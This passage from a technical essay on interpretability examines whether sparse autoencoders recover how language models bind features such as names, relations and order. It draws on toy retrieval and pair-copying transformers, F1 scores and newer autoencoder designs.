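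This objection partly supports the circuits reply, because it implies that activations don't fully reveal the structure of a computation. But it also undermines the usual order of work, in which researchers find the features first and then look for connections between them. If the features are wrong, the connections may be hard to interpret, however accurately researchers calculate them.

In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one defender suggested testing each feature by changing it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Another participant replied that this gives some evidence, but asked how it would distinguish a feature the model uses from a direction that is only similar to it.

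Another defender argued that the choice between "red" and "red square" doesn't matter much. If an autoencoder has found "red square" and "red circle", we can combine their effects on later features to get the effect of "red". For this defender, the concepts need to be understandable to people, even if the model divides things up differently. The reply in support of the post was that the network's individual neurons also contain all the information, divided up differently, and nobody thinks listing them is enough. The purpose of a decomposition is to find the model's own features, and if a method needs the later computation to find them, the activations alone don't reveal them.

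For single objects, the defender's argument about red squares seems right to me to the extent that later effects add up, so the choice is largely one of convenience. The argument is much weaker for binding. As shown earlier, a plain sum of two colours and two shapes can be divided into coloured shapes in two ways, with opposite pairings. Only the model's later behaviour can show whether the model has paired the colours with the shapes at all.

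The post's supporters accept that they have no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may be". Many of its critics agree with them that researchers should use information from later layers. Some newer methods do, including the transcoders used to build attribution graphs, though the post's supporters expect the basic versions of these methods to have similar problems.

A more radical proposal in the post is to decompose the weights directly into circuits, without first finding features in the activations. Circuits would then replace features as the basic units of explanation. Even a perfect decomposition would not contain the fact that Alice lives in Paris. To find that, a researcher would still have to run the model on the text and see what the circuits computed.

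## Do trained sparse autoencoders recover the binding that a model uses?

Nobody knows the full set of features that a large language model uses, so if an autoencoder has no latent for a relation, its training may have failed, or the model may not represent the relation that way. Wattenberg and Viégas called for experiments on toy models that learn to compose features. In a small enough model, researchers can work out the mechanism first and then check whether an autoencoder finds it. Workshop papers from 2025 and 2026 have taken this approach.

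### A model that looks up facts

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 workshop paper, studies a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Its abstract gives the mechanism, the probes' accuracy, the fit of the additive formula below, and the general outcome of the patching and autoencoder experiments. The other figures, including all the autoencoder scores, come only from *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the paper's co-authors.

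Each prompt lists five to eight facts and then asks about one of them. The prompts are synthetic. Translated into ordinary words, one might read "Alice home Paris, Bob home London, Alice office Rome, home Alice ?", and the model should answer "Paris". The question puts the relation before the name, so the model can't answer by continuing a repeated sequence. After training on 16 million examples, the model answered every test question correctly.

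In the first layer, one head writes the name and the relation at the comma after each fact, and these serve as the fact's address. The other head writes the answer, or payload. Linear probes recovered the address from the first head's output and the payload from the second head's output, both with 100% accuracy. They could not recover the payload from the first head's output at all.

The second layer looks up the answer. At the question mark, its two heads compare the address in the question with the address at each comma, then copy the payload from the one that matches. Both heads gave the correct comma their highest score on all 8,000 test prompts. This trained circuit is close to the one built by hand for Alice and Bob in the previous section.

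The model could have learned an unrelated vector for each of the 1,000 possible addresses, which would amount to 1,000 conjunctive features. Instead, it builds each address from parts:

address(name, relation) ≈ μ + u_name + v_relation

Here μ is a vector that all the addresses share. The formula explained 99.8% of the variance between addresses, and the predicted and actual vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.992 even for the address it fitted worst. A person can read these addresses from their parts, unlike the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found, which mark a pair regardless of what its members are.

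The model also uses these addresses. When the researchers copied an address that matched the question onto the comma of another fact, two commas matched and the model's prediction was split between their payloads. When they also corrupted the original address, the model output the other fact's payload. On average, the right answer's logit went from 24.46 above the other payload's to 24.49 below it.

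If one vector had to hold two facts, adding the names and relations together would lose the pairings, as adding colours and shapes did. The additive code works because each fact has its own comma, so the vector at that comma only has to contain one name, one relation and one payload. A list of the features at each position could therefore record all the facts in a prompt with about the simplest dictionary possible. This makes the model a favourable case for feature lists, provided that an autoencoder can find those three parts.

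### What the autoencoders found

The researchers trained one autoencoder on the output of the address head and another on the residual stream after the first layer, which contains both the address and the payload. Each had 1,024 latents, with an average of eight active per vector. The autoencoders reconstructed 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, respectively, and the model still solved the task perfectly with reconstructed activations.

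To score the dictionaries, the researchers took each name, relation, payload or full address and found the single latent that best identified it. They measured the match by the F1 score, which combines precision P (how often the item is present when the latent is active) with recall R (how often the latent is active when the item is present):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect latent scores 1. Linear probes had 100% accuracy in every row of this table.

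| Activations | Item | Mean F1 of the best latent |
|---|---|---|
| Address head | Name | 0.585 |
| Address head | Relation | 0.778 |
| Residual stream | Payload | 0.958 |
| Residual stream | Full address (name and relation) | 0.195 |

A score of 0.585 is hard to interpret. The latent could be active for every "Alice", but with 59% of its activations on other names. Or it could be active only for Alice but miss 59% of the facts about her, perhaps because the dictionary splits "Alice" among several latents by relation.

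For the critic, this is a concrete case of what feature lists miss. A probe reads the address perfectly from the activations, and the model depends on it. The autoencoder must have kept the address too, since its reconstructions preserve the model's accuracy. Yet someone who went through the dictionary one latent at a time would find clean latents for the payloads and nothing comparable for the addresses, which encode the relations.

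A defender can reply that the test for full addresses looks for something that the model doesn't have. (The write-up does not make this argument, but its figures support it.) If the model builds an address by adding two parts, a good dictionary should have a latent for each part and none for the combination. Suppose that an ideal dictionary has a perfect latent for every name and every relation. If the names come from the same set of 100 as the payloads, 1,000 addresses means ten relations. The latent for "Alice" is then active whenever the address is "Alice home", but if all relations are equally common, only a tenth of its activations belong to that address. Its F1 score is

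2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.18

which is slightly below the 0.195 that the real dictionary achieved. The lowest score in the table is thus about what an ideal dictionary would get. A reader who checked whether "Alice" and "home" were both active at a comma would identify the address every time.

Dictionary size also matters. The dictionary has 1,024 latents, but it would need 1,100 to have one for each of the 1,000 addresses and 100 payloads. It would need only 210 to have one for each name, relation and payload.

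Neither point explains the scores for names and relations. On the defender's account, the autoencoder at the address head needed only 110 latents, two active at a time, and should have found them. Allowing eight active latents may have been part of the problem. The vector has two main parts, so an autoencoder can use the extra latents for narrower groups of facts, which improves reconstruction slightly but weakens the match between latents and individual names. Retraining it with only two active latents would test this explanation.

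### Dark matter

The write-up describes its finding as "not a full dark-matter result". Dark matter, as Wattenberg and Viégas use the term, can be undetectable by probes as well as by dictionaries. In one of their examples, taken from older work on binary codes, r is 1 when exactly one of two bits, x and y, is 1, and 0 otherwise. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, r alone gives no information about x, but r and y together determine it. A network could in principle bind two contents this way if it first rearranged the bits of one of them so that order mattered. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence that language models compute such combinations from sparse features, but not that they use them for binding.

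The addresses in the retrieval model are much easier to find than that, because a linear probe suffices. But the researchers could train the probe only because they knew which name and relation belonged to each comma. An autoencoder is supposed to help when nobody has such labels. If a language model tracked a relation that no researcher had thought of, it could go unnoticed in a list of latents even if it were as simple as these addresses.

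### Order in the strengths

A transformer can also store an ordered pair without any direction for order or role. *Order by Scale*, a 2025 workshop paper, found this in a small attention-only transformer. The model represented the pair as a weighted sum, with order carried by the relative sizes of the weights. If the first item has weight 2 and the second has weight 1, the vectors are

(Alice, Bob): r = 2v_Alice + v_Bob

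(Bob, Alice): r = v_Alice + 2v_Bob

This is the additive role scheme, r = Ax + By, with numbers in place of the matrices A and B. Swapping the items changes the vector by a multiple of v_Alice − v_Bob, so the two orders give different vectors even though both use the same two directions. Attention can easily produce such a sum because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. A head with two thirds of its attention on the first item and one third on the second encodes their order.

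Wattenberg and Viégas let a feature's coefficient represent its weight or, in some cases, only its presence. A list that records only presence can't distinguish the two orders, since it contains Alice and Bob for both. Recording strengths solves this by giving "Alice 2, Bob 1" for one order and "Alice 1, Bob 2" for the other. For a single pair, this gives the defender almost everything they could want, since it also uses the same "Alice" direction in both orders, unlike role-specific features, and extends to any new pair of names.

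The strengths are harder to interpret than they look, though. The reader has to know that the stronger item comes first, and has to compare the two, because "Alice 2" would mean that she comes second if Bob were at 4. Strengths may also vary for other reasons. If a passage represents Alice only faintly, at 0.4 of her usual strength, doubling it gives 0.8, and Bob at 1 would appear to come first. And the method doesn't extend to several facts in one vector:

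r = 2v_Alice + v_Bob + 2v_Carol + v_Dan

This fits the pairs (Alice, Bob) and (Carol, Dan), but it fits (Alice, Dan) and (Carol, Bob) equally well.

*Order by Scale* presents its result as a challenge to the view that features are binary and independent. Defenders of feature lists can easily give up the binary assumption, because the lists never required it. Giving up independence is a bigger concession, because a reader who interprets each active feature separately will never see the order.

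### Latents whose values matter

A 2026 follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, trained autoencoders on a model of this kind, whose task was to copy an ordered pair. In one autoencoder, the strength of a single latent correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004.

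Scaling this latent made the model swap the two items in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the latent was active. (Scaling a latent at zero does nothing, so it must have been active in about 64% of cases.) This is good evidence that a latent's value can control order, but weaker evidence about the model's own features. The model has no separate feature for order, yet this autoencoder has a latent for something very close to it. A researcher who treated the autoencoder's latents as a list of the model's parts would get the mechanism wrong, even though editing the latent usually had the expected effect.

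Researchers sometimes discard activation strengths. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) converts every activation above zero to "true" to compare where two models' latents are active across ten million tokens. This is reasonable for finding matching concepts, but it would erase any order stored in the relative strengths.

Autoencoder designs also differ in what they can detect. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each design builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged. For example, top-k autoencoders suit concepts that differ in angle and occupy about the same number of dimensions. If a model encodes a relation in a way that doesn't fit the design's assumption, the relation may not show up as a latent, however long the autoencoder is trained.

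### Adding interactions to the decoder

Several newer designs try to represent combinations directly. To the ordinary decoder's weighted sum, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add directions for pairs and triples of latents:

x̂ = b + Σ z_i a_i + λ₂ Σ z_i z_j b_ij + λ₃ Σ z_i z_j z_k c_ijk

The strengths z come from an ordinary encoder. The pair and triple directions share a small set of components instead of being learned separately, so the extra terms add only 3% to the parameter count for GPT-2 small. In the paper's main example, latents for "star" and "coffee" interact to produce a direction for Starbucks.

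Across four language models, classifiers that used the new latents had F1 scores about 8% higher on average, with similar reconstruction error. An interaction's strength barely correlated with how often the two latents occurred together (0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between an ordinary autoencoder's latents). Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that the interactions capture composition rather than co-occurrence. They also grant that a large enough ordinary autoencoder can learn both parts and combinations and reconstruct well, though it won't show how the parts and combinations are related.

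However, the extra terms depend on the same list of strengths as before, so for binding they have the same limit as the ANDs discussed earlier. If one vector represents a red square and a blue circle, the decoder would also add the direction for "red circle". PolySAE can model what a combination contributes once the right features are together in one vector, but it can't determine which features belong together.

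*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) computes the products earlier, from the activation vector itself. The latents can therefore respond to patterns of co-occurrence in that vector without being limited to what a linear encoder has already extracted, but they still describe one vector at a time.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an autoencoder for OpenLLaMA-3B together with a component that models how the autoencoder's latents combine. Together, they had 41.3% lower reconstruction error than an ordinary autoencoder and distorted the model's next-word predictions about half as much. But when Claflin added the component to an autoencoder he had already trained, the component's linear part made up 95.5% of the correction. By the paper's formula, that part is another weighted sum of the same latents, so it provides little evidence about interactions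 between them. Claflin suggests that much larger ordinary autoencoders might learn some of this linear part.

Changing one item in the non-linear part affected formal and emotional vocabulary in a way that the two dimensions' separate effects didn't account for (p = 0.027). It was unclear what the item stood for. The texts that activated such items most strongly tended to yield words like "that" or punctuation marks, and Claflin concedes that the items are largely opaque to inspection. An item that represents a combination doesn't give the defender a readable feature list if its meaning is unclear.

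### Adding context

Ordinary autoencoders also process each position separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that the usual training objective amounts to assuming that the features at different positions are independent. This assumption is badly wrong for language models. In the models they examined, the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector.

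Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each vector into a part that it predicts from earlier positions, using its own learned attention, and a part that is new at the current position, which it describes with a sparse dictionary. They report that the predictable part correctly reflects the structure of garden-path sentences, which readers initially misread, and marks the boundaries between events in stories. Existing autoencoders had significant trouble with both.

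This is the most promising of the new designs for binding, because sentence structure is close to the question of who did what. But the usual automatic labelling of latents suits the novel part rather than the predictable part. To explain how the predictable part represents Alice and her city, a researcher would also have to explain why the tool's own attention linked those two positions, which is the same question that arose about the model.

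*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a smaller change, training some latents to stay similar from one token to the next and leaving the rest free to vary. The steady latents should capture topics well, but they can't mark the dog and the man differently within a sentence unless a latent represents the whole fact, which would make it a conjunctive feature again.

### Training, scoring and the feature picture

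An autoencoder may do poorly because it learned the wrong directions, which better training could fix. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) traced one such failure in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They built vectors by adding known features and kept some combinations out of the training data. Autoencoders did poorly on the new combinations. The researchers then replaced the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best sparse description of each vector separately. This didn't fix the problem when they kept the autoencoder's dictionary of learned directions, but with the true dictionary, the slower method recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tested.

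This gives the defender reason to expect better scores for names and relations in the retrieval model, but not for pairings. The vectors in these experiments were sums of individual features, and even the true dictionary can't recover pairings from such sums.

A poor result may also come from the scoring method, as the 0.195 for full addresses probably does. Any test that matches each item to one latent will penalise a dictionary that spreads the item over several. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that latents for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B often occur in clusters, especially in small dictionaries, and that the latents in a cluster can together map out an interpretable subspace. Scoring is harder still in language models because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, researchers know so little about the true features that they have trouble measuring success.

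Neither better training nor better scoring would remove the problem shown by the pair-copying model. An autoencoder could find the directions for Alice and Bob perfectly, and a list of active latents would still omit their order. Some information may not suit a sparse list. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues hypothesise that activations contain a dense part with few dimensions, and they add a small linear channel beside the autoencoder to absorb it. The order of entities might well belong to this part, since every entity has a place in the order and the order subspaces found in attention heads had only two or three dimensions. If so, the channel would make the dictionary cleaner by removing some of the binding information from it.

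A dictionary with the right parts may still not explain what they do together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes to measure this by removing latents one at a time and in groups, then checking whether the separate effects add up to the joint effect. The earlier toy example shows how this test would work for an address. In that example, Alice lives in Paris and works in Rome, and Bob lives in London. The question is where Alice lives, and a matching name and a matching relation each add 4 to a head's score.

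| Removed from Paris's address | Score at Paris | Score at Rome | Score at London | Attention to Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Name | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Relation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.01 |

Removing either part lowers the attention on Paris by about 0.63, so the separate effects add up to 1.26, which is more than the head's total attention of 1. Removing both lowers it by only 0.96. A list of the parts' individual effects would therefore describe the lookup poorly, even though the two parts are the right ones.

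### From toy models to language models

The retrieval model had an easier task than any language model. Its facts all had the same form, a comma marked the end of each one, and it had no MLPs to transform the address after the first layer wrote it. An autoencoder might do better on natural text because names and relations are sparser there, or much worse because thousands of other features compete for its latents. The results on order come from an even simpler task, and *Order by Scale* leaves the search for the same mechanism in language models to future work.

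*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct's activations for attributes form a rough grid, with attributes of the same entity lined up in one direction and attributes with the same relation in the other. This is encouraging because a sum of an entity part and a relation part would produce such a grid, but the parts here mark the order in which the text introduced each entity and relation, not their content. Researchers could train an autoencoder on these activations to see whether it learns latents for the rows and columns or a separate latent for each cell.
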